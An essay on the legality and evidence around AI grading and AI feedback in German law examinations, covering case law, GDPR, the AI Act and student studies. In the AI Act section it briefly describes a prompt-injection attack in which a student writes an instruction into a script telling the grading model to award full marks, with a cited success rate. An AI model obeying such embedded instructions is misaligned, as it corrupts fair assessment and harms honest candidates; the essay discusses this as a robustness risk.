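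The same judgment allowed second examiners to know the first examiner's grade. A Bavarian judgment on a teaching examination, *Anforderungen und Umfang von Prüfungsentscheidungen* (2024), also found this constitutional. When a candidate objects to a grade, the Düsseldorf ruling also allows the second examiner to know the first examiner's report and adopt it in full, as beck-aktuell's *Erstes Staatsexamen* (2026) reports.

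Courts do not assume that an examiner loses independence by knowing another examiner's grade, although research shows that graders drift towards a grade they have seen. By analogy, an examiner's grade would not be unlawful merely because the examiner had seen a model's proposal. The analogy is limited because the other examiner, unlike a model, is a qualified person who has read the script and must answer for the grade.

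### Giving reasons and reconsidering a grade

The 2019 judgment concerned a student of interpreting in Saxony who had failed the second retake of an oral test. The student complained that the examiners had listed only mistakes, applied an excessive standard and set too difficult a topic. The examination board rejected the complaint without hearing from all the examiners. The lower courts accepted this because the examiners had already explained the grade in writing.

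The BVerwG disagreed. Candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for a grade so that they can raise specific objections. The examiners must then reconsider their judgement in light of those objections, and written reasons given beforehand cannot replace this reconsideration. The court sees it as compensation for the limited review that judges can offer. More than six years had passed and one examiner could recall the test only in part, so the student was allowed another attempt.

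Reconsideration is more limited than grading from scratch. Each examiner keeps the original frame of reference, decides alone whether to uphold the disputed judgements, and gives reasons. The same court later clarified that examiners need not confine themselves to objections that would succeed individually (Landesanwaltschaft Bayern, 2024). Candidates need only cast doubt on the reasons for particular judgements, but a general complaint that the grading was too strict is not enough.

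These rules are hard to satisfy if an examiner has merely approved a model's grade. The examiner would have few judgements to reconsider and no frame of reference of their own to return to. Running the model again with the candidate's objections in the prompt would not help, because only the examiners may reconsider the grade. The court also forbids examination authorities to sort the objections and forward only the substantiated ones, so by the same reasoning they could not have a model do the sorting.

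The judgment also requires legal rules for the grading procedure, and administrative practice is not enough. These rules belong in a state ordinance for state examinations and in the university's own regulations for university examinations. They must fix how many examiners grade a performance and what happens when they disagree, since both can change the result.

### Scripts as personal data

In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in Nowak (C-434/16) that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The case concerned a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an examination and asked to see his script. The ruling applies whether or not the examiner can identify the candidate while marking, so data protection law still covers scripts marked under code numbers in the written state examinations.

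Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an examination office or university needs a legal basis for having a model process scripts. If it sends them to an outside company, it also needs a data processing contract with that company. It can avoid the transfer by running an open model on its own computers, but open models have so far graded less accurately than the best closed ones. Even with its own model, it must decide who may see the scripts and how long to keep them. Candidates' right of access would presumably cover comments that a model has written about them.

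Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions. A person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

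A failed state examination clearly has such effects. Consent would be a weak basis for automating the grading decision, because candidates who want to enter the profession cannot easily refuse the state's conditions. The same doubt about consent given to public authorities appears in the GDPR's recitals.

### When a score becomes the decision

In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the party receiving it draws strongly on it (C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that the person could otherwise be left without protection, because the bank would not know how the score came about and the agency would say that it had decided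 nothing. An examination office might make a similar argument, that the model only supplies a number and the examiner decides.

The parallel is closest where an outside company calculates the grade and an examiner adopts it. If the examination office runs the model itself, it is responsible for both the score and the decision, so that gap does not arise. Article 22 can still apply, because an examiner who approves every proposed grade without reviewing the script makes no real decision.

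Nagl considers it unsettled how much review is enough. An examiner who reads the script, forms a view and then changes a 6 to a 7 because the model flagged an overlooked passage has clearly made a decision, while one who approves sixty proposals in an hour has not. An examiner who skims each script and looks closely only if the proposal seems odd falls between the two. Data protection law may leave room for argument about whether that examiner has made a decision, but the 2002 judgment leaves little, because it requires an independent evaluation of every script.

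A person subject to a solely automated decision may also ask how it was made. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A general description of how language models work would likewise not be enough to explain a grade.

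### Why the AI Act treats grading systems as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies the use of AI to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer a person's further learning (Annex III, point 3(b)). The reason given in the recitals is that such systems can determine the course of someone's education and career, and thus their ability to earn a living, and that badly designed ones can discriminate or repeat old patterns of discrimination. The classification depends on the intended use, so high measured accuracy does not change it.

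The Act separates providers, who develop a system or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, who use it.

| Role | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks; control the quality of data; document and log the system; make human oversight possible; ensure accuracy and robustness |
| Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with authority to intervene; keep the logs; tell candidates about the system |
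| Public body as deployer | Also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |

A university that buys a grading system is a deployer. If it develops one and uses it for its own students, it is normally both provider and deployer. Candidates may demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them.

Robustness against manipulation may be the hardest of these duties to meet. A student could write an instruction into the script telling the model to award full marks. Nagl cites a study of rubric-based graders in which such instructions succeeded in 56.9 per cent of attacks on average. An examiner who reads the script would probably notice an instruction in plain words, but a model grading alone lacks that protection.

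Systems that serve only scientific research fall outside the Act. It is unclear how long a university prototype can rely on this exemption once students regularly receive its grades. Another exemption covers systems that do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they only prepare a human assessment. Nagl thinks a system that proposes grades is unlikely to qualify, because its proposal shapes the examiner's decision.

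A system that checks grades after the examiner has finished has a better chance of qualifying for the exemption. The AI Act's recitals give the example of a system that compares a teacher's grades with that teacher's earlier grading pattern and flags anomalies, but a model that grades every script afresh does more than this. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people, and a candidate could argue that automatically scoring an identifiable person's legal skill is profiling.

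The duties for the high-risk uses on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027, which gives universities more time to document and test their systems. The postponement does not affect the GDPR or German examination law, both of which already apply.

### Gehring's argument that AI grading is unlawful

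In *Kopernikus wäre durchgefallen* ("Copernicus would have failed"), the legal scholar Gehring (2026) argues that AI grading of the state examinations is currently unlawful. Gehring bases this claim on examination law, fundamental rights and the principle that the state needs a legal basis for interfering with those rights (*Gesetzesvorbehalt*). Gehring also makes a technical argument about what language models can do.

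The case law strongly supports the objection from examination law if a model replaces the examiner, because the examiner must read and judge the script and be able to reconsider the grade later. The objection is much weaker if the examiner only consults the model, since courts already accept sample solutions, point schemes and another examiner's report as aids.

The 2019 judgment also supports the need for a legal basis. If an ordinance has to set the number of examiners because that number affects the result, the same should apply to the use of a model that affects the result. Nagl reaches the same conclusion, but no court has decided the question. A state could remove this obstacle by amending its ordinance, though fundamental rights would limit the amendment because the BVerwG derives the right to reconsideration from the constitution. An ordinance that abolished the examiner would have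 to offer candidates some equivalent protection.

A machine can lawfully mark multiple-choice examinations, but this does not establish that it may mark case solutions. In a multiple-choice examination, people exercise their judgement beforehand, when they write the questions and decide which answers are correct. The setter of a case cannot decide on every answer in advance, because a candidate may give a defensible one that nobody foresaw, and someone still has to judge it.

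### Do models only match tokens?

Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Gehring's technical argument is that they therefore do not grasp content. In this account, a model grades by comparing the tokens of a script with those of the expected solution and calculating how well they match. This would work for ordinary answers but fail for original ones.

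Gehring illustrates the point with the sentence "Anna gave Lisa the bicycle because she no longer needed it." Asked who "she" is, the model GPT-6 Luna answered that the sentence is ambiguous. Gehring accepts that this is grammatically correct but considers it misplaced, because the context shows that Anna no longer needed the bicycle. But one cautious answer about a pronoun is weak evidence about grading. The answer allowed for both readings, so a prompt asking for the more likely one would have been a better test.

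The description of grading fits the word-overlap measures that Nagl and colleagues calculated for BenGER better than it fits a model grader. Those measures correlate only loosely with the model grader's scores. In Al Zubaer and colleagues' study, GPT-5's grades also agreed to some extent with those of human graders when it had no expected solution, and the models in the Thai study detected that a decisive provision was missing. A model produces its output by predicting tokens, but this alone does not determine how well it can assess an argument.

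Gehring's conclusion about original solutions is more plausible than the explanation for it. Nagl cites research in which models without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions that the models could answer themselves. A sample solution helps a grader assess the expected reasoning, but helps little with a good argument for the opposite view. On Anna's plan to leave the bicycle at the station, the grader would have to work out for itself whether such an argument is sound. BenGER's grader disagreed with human reviewers particularly often about solutions that reached their result by different reasoning.

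Language models that grade legal answers have not been tested on defensible but unexpected solutions, and nobody knows how often human examiners mark such solutions as wrong. In a fair test, several experts would first agree on which of a set of unusual solutions are defensible, and then both the models and human examiners would grade the whole set.

Even a model that recognised every defensible solution would not be an examiner under current law, so the legal objection would still stand. If the technical objection proved correct, it would count against using the model even where the law permits it, such as for feedback to students.

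### The case for a second reader

Supporters of AI assistance can argue from the same constitutional principles. The BVerwG values having several examiners because this makes the result more objective and reduces the risk of favouring or disadvantaging individuals. Large gaps between a model's grade and a human examiner's have revealed human errors, so refusing to use models as a check could leave candidates with grades that contain avoidable mistakes.

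The court's reasoning concerns several people who each form their own judgement, so it does not make a model an additional examiner. But a model's grade could prompt the examiners to look again without counting as a vote. Suppose two examiners give a script 4 and 5 points, and the model then gives it 9. The office returns the script to both examiners, who decide whether they overlooked something. If they did not, their grades stand.

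This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty with a proposed grade, because the examiners read the script and decide on a grade before they see the model's result. It would still change some candidates' grades, so equal treatment requires the office to check every script and to fix in advance how large a gap between the examiners' grade and the model's triggers another review. Returning only low grades for review would help the candidates who received them but leave errors in other grades uncorrected. In line with the 2019 judgment, these details should be in the examination rules.

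A second reader cannot reveal errors it shares with the examiners, and false alarms take up examiners' time. If most flagged scripts were graded correctly, examiners may begin to dismiss the flags. These are reasons to test the arrangement first, but they do not make it unlawful.

### Three ways of using a model

The table applies the rules to practice papers and to two arrangements for examinations that count.

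| Rule | Feedback on practice papers | Proposal that an examiner reviews | Grade with no examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal evaluation | Does not apply if the result has no official consequences | Satisfied if the examiner reads and judges every script | Violated |
| Basis in the examination rules | Unnecessary | Probably necessary | Necessary, but insufficient under current case law |
| Article 22 GDPR | Unlikely to apply | Depends on how substantive the review is | Applies, so an exception and safeguards are necessary |
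| Other data protection rules | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Probably apply | Probably apply | Apply |

AI grading is easiest to justify for practice feedback. Students can take part voluntarily, as in the Passau trial, and can ignore a grade they find implausible. Gehring reports that Passau already uses its own system on a voluntary basis in the advanced civil-law course and offers eight practice papers with AI grading alongside a lecture on contracts. The AI Act makes no general exception for practice, because its definition includes results used to steer further learning. Universität Passau also sees unresolved questions of data protection and academic freedom. The professors who set the papers would have to be convinced, and some reject AI grading completely. The faculty therefore does not consider a simple majority enough to change the system.

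In an examination that counts, an examiner who reviews a model's grading proposals must still read every script, which limits how much time the model can save. Passau's plan to have people look only at flagged practice scripts would therefore be unlawful in such an examination. The examiner may use the proposal to find passages, check the points or question a first impression. The law does not require the examiner to form a view before opening the proposal, but doing so would make it easier to show that the grade was the examiner's own.

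German examination law and the GDPR each restrict grading without a human examiner. Examination law would require a personal evaluation even if the candidate consented or a statute satisfied Article 22 of the GDPR. If a state changed its examination law, an automated grade would still need an exception and safeguards under the GDPR. The state would also have to decide who reconsiders the grade when a candidate objects. If it chose a qualified person who reads the script and judges it afresh, a human examiner would still have to grade the script of every candidate who objects.

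## AI help and AI feedback in law study

Examination law allows students to use language models when they practise. They can have a model write or improve a case solution, or have it mark one they wrote. Experiments show that students produce better case solutions with a model's help. It is much less clear whether they know more law afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from short trials outside Germany.

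### Case solutions written with a model

At the Benchathon, participants were randomly assigned, for each case, to work with or without AI. Nagl and colleagues collected 155 solutions co-written with AI and 65 unaided ones. Participants had the same two hours under both conditions, and those working with AI could use any language model, or several, through their own accounts.

BenGER's model grader gave the co-written solutions an average of 65.7 raw points, 15.7 more than the unaided ones. The pass rate was 88 per cent for co-written solutions and 52 per cent for unaided ones. The gain was 13 to 14 points in civil and criminal law and 20 points in public law. Nagl and colleagues put the overall difference at about 2.8 grade points by scaling 100 raw points evenly to 18. But their own conversion table, which is not even, gives averages of 8.50 and 4.72, so the difference is closer to 3.8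 grade points.

Human reviewers blind-graded 15 solutions of each kind and scored the co-written ones 13.6 points higher (95 per cent interval −1.2 to 29.5). This estimate is close to the model grader's, but the sample alone is too small to establish that AI helped.

The two groups are so unequal in size because participants could skip cases. The table counts their submissions, including eight that they cancelled.

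| Participants | People | Unaided | Co-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal training | 5 | 5 | 28 |
| Law students | 14 | 41 | 60 |
| Graduates | 7 | 10 | 38 |
| Trainees | 7 | 16 | 30 |

Nagl and colleagues argue that less experienced participants dropped out of unaided work more often, so the 15.7 points understate the true gain. The table only partly supports this, because graduates also avoided unaided work. The 23 participants who submitted both kinds of solution scored 13.1 points higher with AI (95 per cent interval 8.2 to 18.0). If the unaided solutions had come mainly from stronger participants, this within-person difference should have been larger than 15.7. However, participants probably skipped the cases they found hardest, which would inflate their unaided scores. These effects are small compared with the gain, which appears in every version of the analysis.

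### What the person added

The co-written solutions averaged 65.7 raw points, and the four flagship models averaged 65.8 on their own. Nagl and colleagues tested for a difference of more than five points between these averages and ruled it out. The three best models averaged 68.1 without human help.

On average, the participants did not improve on what a leading model would have written by itself. They may have handed in the model's text almost unchanged, or corrected some mistakes and introduced others. They may also have used weaker models and considerably improved those models' answers. A score of 65.7 points is 7 points above GPT-5.4 mini's own average but almost 4 points below Claude Opus 4.7's. Nagl and colleagues did not record which models people used, so their data cannot separate these cases. A later experiment could save the model's first draft and grade it alongside the final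 solution.

A good co-written solution is also weak evidence of its author's own legal ability. Only 19 of the 155 co-written solutions failed, and people with no legal training wrote at least 27. Even if all 19 failures were theirs, at least eight of their solutions passed. These participants had not learned in two hours to solve a German law case. To find out what people learn from working with a model, researchers have to test them again without it.

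### Working without AI afterwards

The best-known early experiment, Choi and Schwarcz's *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), compared law students' exam results with and without GPT-4. Duncan reports in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* that 48 students at the University of Minnesota sat one exam unaided, were trained in prompting and then sat a second exam with the model. Their multiple-choice scores rose by 29 percentage points, but their essays did not improve. JD Journal reports a gain of 45 points for the weakest students and a loss of about 20 for the strongest.

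Some of this levelling may not be due to AI. If the researchers ranked students by the first exam, those who had a bad day would tend to do better the second time anyway, and those who had a good day would tend to do worse. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so its failure to improve essays is weak evidence about the help students can get now.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a randomised trial with the same model, which found large gains in speed but only slight, uneven gains in quality on realistic legal tasks. The form of the help can also matter. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this with 206 law students reading legal complaints. Highlighted passages cut their working time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

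Four professors at Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, then tested what happens when students lose access to AI. About 100 advanced students took part. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study, they completed four tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law:

1. Summarise a legal rule from five sources in up to 75 minutes. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
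2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Apply the rule to a client's problem in up to 60 minutes, without AI but with their own summary from the first task.
4. Revise that analysis in 20 minutes, this time with Gemini for everyone.

The AI group wrote summaries that were 50 to 70 per cent better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. It did no worse on the six closed-book multiple-choice questions and better on the client's problem. Minnesota Law takes this as a sign that early use of AI strengthened the students' independent reasoning. A simpler explanation for the result on the client's problem is that the AI group had better notes for that task, and good notes help even someone who has learned nothing extra. The closed-book test is the cleaner measure of learning. It showed no harm from AI and no clear benefit, but a test with only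 six questions could easily miss a modest difference.

In the last task, weak analyses often improved, while some strong ones got worse. Chance variation in grading could again explain part of this. But the pattern fits the earlier Minnesota results, and it matters for good students who ask a model to polish a finished case solution, because the model may replace a careful argument with a smoother, more ordinary one.

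Trials outside law have had conflicting results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied a new topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without it, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. The advantage remained a week later. Their unaided essays also improved in style and relevance, especially among students who had used the AI to explain concepts. Those students had chosen to work that way, so they may have been more motivated to begin with.

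*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports an experiment in which students who wrote with AI improved their essays more than others, but gained no more knowledge, were no better at applying it elsewhere, and spent less effort on planning and checking their own work. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School cites a Cornell study in which students who had used AI on a first task did worse on later ones and gave up sooner.

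The disagreement may arise because the students used AI for different things. A student who asks why Ben keeps custody of a bicycle he cannot see still has to write the subsumption, while one who asks for the finished subsumption skips the part of the exercise that the examination tests.

A longer classroom experiment, by Thibault Schrepel in Amsterdam, compared law students who were not allowed to use ChatGPT, students who used it without guidance and students who were trained to use it. Hacker reports that all three groups did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge. On a take-home exam in 2024, the trained group averaged 7.65, compared with 6.67 for the group without access. The trained group may have scored higher because it had help while writing the exam at home, not because it had learned more. The gap narrowed in 2025, as students became familiar with the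 tools on their own.

None of this shows whether relying on AI harms German students over the many months they spend preparing for the state examination. It could do harm over a year even if it does none in an afternoon. Hacker cites research in which young people who relied heavily on AI scored lower on critical thinking, but such comparisons cannot show whether AI weakened their thinking or weaker thinkers relied on it more.

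### Noticing wrong law

Students who learn from a model also need to recognise its mistakes. They can catch an invented court decision by searching for it in a database, but looking up a real provision won't show them that the model has misapplied it. If a model examines Anna's bicycle ride as fraud, a student who looks up the fraud provision will find it in the Criminal Code, as cited. In BenGER, open-weight models chose the wrong norm more often than the flagships, so students who use them run a greater risk.

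A chatbot's tone gives little warning that its answer is wrong. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 9, Perplexity gave nine and ChatGPT four. The chatbots got 80 to 100 per cent of the cases on the formation of contracts right, but only 50 to 70 per cent of the ten cases on a 2018 reform and related developments. The prompt told them to rule like a supreme court judge, which may have made them sound surer than usual.

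The same researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after a bad experience, but it could also be the other way round, since students who check more will find more invented citations. About 71 per cent had received no training in the ethical use of AI, although 82 per cent knew that citing an invented case in court could have legal consequences.

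The survey measures how careful students say they are, not whether they would find the flaw in a flawed answer. No experiment has yet tested this for German case solutions. Researchers could give students at different stages the same AI-written solutions, some with an invented decision and others with a real but inapplicable provision, and ask them to correct the text. Experience alone does not guarantee that people check. Hacker reports that courts in Cologne and Frankfurt have reprimanded lawyers for relying on citations that AI had invented.

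### Why students get little feedback

Students can learn from marking only if the marker tells them what to change. In Passau's examination course, students had complained for several semesters about sparse or superficial comments. One student received four remarks on a 14-page script: "too brief" twice, "wrong at this point" and "too much". Others got only a completed points table.

Universität Passau attributes this largely to the pay. A marker earns 12.80 euros for each script from a five-hour exam. Someone who spends an hour on each script earns less than the statutory minimum wage of 13.90 euros an hour, while someone who spends 20 minutes earns 38.40 euros an hour. The faculty's research staff used to do much of the marking for extra pay, but an objection based on social insurance law has practically ended this. Judges and attorneys have little spare time, and many already mark for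 the state examinations.

Other universities face similar limits. Frankfurt pays 10 euros per script, Cologne about 11 and Hamburg about 20. Passau calculates that matching the state's rate of 13.84 euros would cost another 10,400 euros a year without making the work much more attractive. The faculty would have to save the money elsewhere, for example on the individual coaching for examination candidates that Kramer and Hettich describe. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) note in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* that instructors of large courses in other subjects also often have to give everyone general feedback.

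There is little direct evidence that individual feedback raises law grades. The most relevant German trial tested LegalWriter, a University of Kassel program that marks which sentences of a student's text follow the appraisal style. Its developers trained it on 413 solutions to civil-law cases. Hacker reports that students who practised with it in a voluntary course in Hamburg followed the style better and earned higher grades on practice exams than a control group. However, LegalWriter checks form, and a student can label every step correctly but still argue badly about a legal question such as custody.

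*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a trial by Meyer and colleagues that tested whether the benefit carries over to a new text. Students who received AI feedback on their writing revised it slightly better than those who received only a general instruction to revise (0.19 standard deviations). On a new writing task, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. Yet the students rated the AI feedback as far more useful, by 1.19 standard deviations. Universities that judge a system by student ratings can therefore greatly overestimate how much it helps.

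### How German students rate AI feedback

Researchers in Passau and Erlangen began collecting such ratings in winter 2023/24. According to Hackl and Nonn (2025), 207 students took part through an online course on the appraisal style and exam technique, in which GPT-4 and human markers gave feedback. The University of Passau reports that the resulting study by Hackl and colleagues draws on 168 student evaluations. Newer systems write much fuller comments than GPT-4 did, so the June 2026 trial in Passau is a better guide to what students think of current tools.

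After that trial, 50 of the 145 students whose scripts the AI systems had marked filled in an anonymous questionnaire. The table shows their average star ratings, as reported in the University of Passau's *Evaluation KI-Korrektur*.

| | Human marker | KlausurenKIste | DeepWrite | Institute for legal didactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the margin | 1.65 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 4.02 |
| Clarity of the final comment | 1.92 | 3.60 | 3.79 | 4.11 |
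| Reasons for the grade | 2.33 | 3.77 | 3.87 | 4.15 |
| Advice for future exams | 1.63 | 3.38 | 3.85 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 1.94 | 3.57 | 3.60 | 4.13 |

Of these 50 students, 34 wanted only AI marking in future and eight wanted only human marking. Among 31 others who had not submitted their scripts to the AI systems, 41 per cent wanted only AI marking and the same share wanted only human marking. Most students in the survey would like a combination of the two where possible.

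The AI systems were compared with weak human feedback, since many of the human markers' comments were only a few words long. The students also knew which feedback came from a machine and which grade came with it. The institute's system, which they liked best, was also the most generous grader. Leniency cannot fully explain the students' ratings, because DeepWrite graded more strictly than the human markers and was still rated much higher.

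Students criticised the AI comments mainly for being long and repetitive, and one student received almost 17 pages. More seriously, two systems marked a view on a section of the Civil Code as wrong although it was defensible according to the sample solution, and one of them repeated the criticism at every later step. Another system objected to a correct citation. DeepWrite repeatedly marked the structure of one student's solution as wrong, although the student had followed the method taught in the course. The student wrote that, with less experience, they would have found such criticism deeply unsettling.

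These students noticed the errors because they knew better or could compare four sets of comments. The questionnaire does not show how many wrong comments students believed. A beginner with feedback from only one AI system is less able to spot wrong comments, but also needs feedback most.

### Passau's own system and Harvey's agreements

Passau used the criticism to develop its own system, which it first tried on a practice exam in July 2026. The new version writes a final comment of about two pages, advice for future exams and marginal notes of a few words. It replaces students' names with codes valid for only one exam, and Passau's contracts forbid the AI providers from training on the scripts.

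Gehring reports that the system was in voluntary use by October and that the university presents the AI-marked papers in its contracts lecture as an easy way to practise. Students who volunteer for extra papers are probably keener than the rest, so comparing their later grades with everyone else's would overstate the system's benefit. Passau could learn more by randomly choosing which students receive AI comments first and which receive them later, then giving both groups a new case to solve unaided.

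Since the winter semester of 2026, four other institutions (Bucerius Law School, Leipzig, Hannover and EBS) have offered their students free access to Harvey, an American AI platform for law firms, according to beck-aktuell's *Legal Tech* (2026). The company also provides training in contract analysis, research and document review. Hannover plans to use the platform in a new short programme on AI and law. Leipzig's dean, Marc Desens, points out that all students get the same access, whatever their means.

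The company has its own interest in the arrangement, since students who learn on its platform may want to keep using it at work. It is unclear whether the universities will renew the agreements after the first year. Practice with Harvey can teach students to direct a model and check its output, which employers increasingly expect. But the state examination still requires them to write the case solution themselves, and Passau's system, which comments on students' own attempts, is closer to that task.

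### When a practice grade is too generous

A practice grade has no official effect, but students use it to decide what to revise and when to register for the examination. One Passau student received 33 raw points and a 3 from the human marker, but 49 raw points and a 5 from the institute's system. The student noticed that the system often gave full points even when it pointed out a mistake, and warned that anyone who relied on it alone would greatly overestimate their ability. Someone who believed the 5 might stop revising a subject they would fail, or turn down help they need. The harm is greatest for candidates who can no longer use the early attempt, because they can repeat the state part only once.

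Practising more does not correct a consistent bias in grading. If a grader is typically two points off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the error in a student's average shrinks to about 0.7 points over nine papers (2/√9). But if the grader is always one point too generous, the average stays one point too high however many papers the student writes.

Grades that are too harsh can also mislead. The human marker failed another Passau student with 3 points, while the three AI systems gave 8, 8 and 6. A student who trusted only the 3 might put off an examination they were ready for. The faculty regards practice marking as an approximation. It expects someone who regularly scores 8 in the course to pass the state examination, but would not predict the grade. With students' consent, the faculty could compare AI grades with the same students' later state examination results and tell the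 next year's students how much the two usually differ, which would make the AI grades more informative.

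## What the examinations certify when models can pass them

Anyone who has passed both state examinations can become an attorney without a further test. The state therefore lets people advise clients, and perhaps later become judges, based largely on 13 to 19 written papers and two oral examinations. It infers from the written papers that a candidate can solve legal cases, and from this skill that the candidate is fit to practise. Both inferences are reasonable for a person who worked alone. If a language model passes, its papers are only partial evidence that it can solve legal cases, and that skill does not show that it is fit to practise.

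### From a script to a licence

According to Hochschule Düsseldorf's guidance on cheating (2026), examiners can assess a performance accurately only if the candidate produced it personally and without outside help. The first inference depends on this condition, and supervision ensures that it is met in the state examinations. Each paper also contains new facts, so a candidate who does well on several papers can very probably solve others.

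A model that solves many unpublished cases also has a skill, however it works internally. Results on the cases that Nagl and colleagues wrote for BenGER and on the private cases from Passau support this. But almost all of these cases resemble the first examination, in which the facts are complete and undisputed. If the text says that Anna meant to keep Ben's bicycle, the examinee takes that as fact. In a law office, Anna might say that she was going to bring it back, and her lawyer would have to ask where she was riding, whether anyone saw her and what she did with the bicycle that evening.

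The first examination does not test whether people can ask such questions either. For that, the state relies on the practical training, where supervisors see the trainee at work, and on the second examination with its case files. It also makes the ordinary assumption that a person who can explain why Anna's intention matters will think to ask about it. Nobody should assume this of a model. A model may well ask good questions, but this needs a separate test, with a client who leaves things out or lies.

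The same is true of consistency. A judge who has decided one bicycle case can remember it when deciding the next, and an appeal court can correct a judge who treats like cases differently. A model may answer the same question differently the second time, and it has no access to its other answers unless someone supplies them. A test would give it pairs of cases that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the names, and count how often the results differ.

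No test result would make a model responsible for legal advice, and a model has no licence to lose if the advice is wrong. Guidance from the Federal Chamber of Lawyers, which Hacker summarises, requires attorneys to review all AI output independently and keep final control. The client can hold the attorney liable for wrong advice.

### GPT-4 and the American bar examination

The first prominent dispute about a model passing a law examination concerned the bar exam in the United States. In 2023, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues reported in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that the model had scored about 297 of 400 points on the Uniform Bar Examination, enough to pass in every state that uses it. OpenAI announced that this score put GPT-4 in roughly the top tenth of test takers.

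Eric Martínez checked the ranking in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). The top-tenth figure came from a comparison with a February sitting, when many candidates are repeating the examination after failing in July. Other comparison groups gave much lower estimates:

| Comparison group | Share GPT-4 outscored, whole examination | Share GPT-4 outscored, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90% | |
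| July candidates | below 69% | about 48% |
| First-time candidates | about 62% | about 42% |
| Candidates who passed | about 48% | about 15% |

Martínez also questioned the essay scores, because the researchers had not followed the official grading procedure. The essays are the part of the exam closest to a German case solution, and GPT-4 was weaker on them. Much of its total score came from multiple-choice questions.

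GPT-4 is out of date, and its score is no longer needed to show that models can pass law examinations, but the mistake made in ranking it against American candidates is still easy to repeat. A German pass depends less on the other candidates, because the grading scale describes a standard of performance. But a claim that a model "beats most candidates" still depends on which candidates it is compared with. In Baden-Württemberg, candidates who use the early attempt fail far less often than those who first sit the examination later, so the same script would rank quite differently in the two groups.

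### Invented authorities in German courts

Hacker cites two German court decisions on attorneys who submitted citations that AI tools had made up. The local court in Cologne held that lawyers must not do this because it makes the law harder to find, misleads readers who do not know better and damages the reputation of the rule of law. The regional court in Frankfurt held that a lawyer's basic duties include not inventing citations and not adopting a chatbot's citations without checking them.

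A German attorney has normally passed both state examinations, so these cases are evidence about people's reliance on models as much as about the models themselves. They show that passing the examinations does not guarantee careful checking. They also show that the licence adds accountability, since the courts had someone to hold responsible.

Two decisions are not enough to tell how common the problem is. A court notices an invented decision only if someone looks it up, and even then the court may not write about it. Researchers could get a better estimate by checking every citation in a random sample of court filings. They would also have to read the cited decisions to catch real ones that do not support the argument.

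Specialised software reduces the risk but does not remove it. In a study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Hacker, commercial legal research tools that draw on a database before answering still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of the questions. Those were early products, and current ones may do much better, but a pass in a written examination would not show this, because candidates do not have to check whether a source is genuine. They work from statutes they can trust in the first examination and from approved commentaries in the second.

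### Take-home papers at 47 faculties

Models also threaten the first inference for people who write without supervision. Law students write case solutions and seminar papers at home over several weeks, and a grade for such a paper no longer shows who did the work. *Juristisches Prüfen 2030* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by a group of German law professors, expects that universities will in practice be unable to keep AI out of these papers and says they could turn into mere "prompt contests".

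Others think this goes too far. *Ob und wie KI bei juristischen Hausarbeiten hilft* (Drießen, 2026) presents the work of Renate Schaub of Ruhr-Universität Bochum, who doubts that ChatGPT can produce a paper on a legal topic at the push of a button. According to Hacker, a project in Saarbrücken found in 2025 that AI tools made many errors and often wrote mediocre content. But a student can gain an advantage without getting a finished paper from the model, because an outline, a list of the disputed points and a first draft of the hardest section would already do much of the work that the paper is meant to test.

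Claudia Jandek, a legal technology specialist, surveyed the rules on AI use at all 47 German law faculties in 2026. In beck-aktuell's *Generelle KI-Verbote an der Uni gehen an der Realität vorbei* (2026), she says the rules differ widely and were changing even while she collected them. Some come from the faculty and others from a single professor's chair, but everywhere they mainly cover take-home papers. Jandek considers blanket bans unrealistic and thinks the effect on learning matters more than whether AI is allowed. Würzburg will make a lecture on AI compulsory early in the course from summer 2027.

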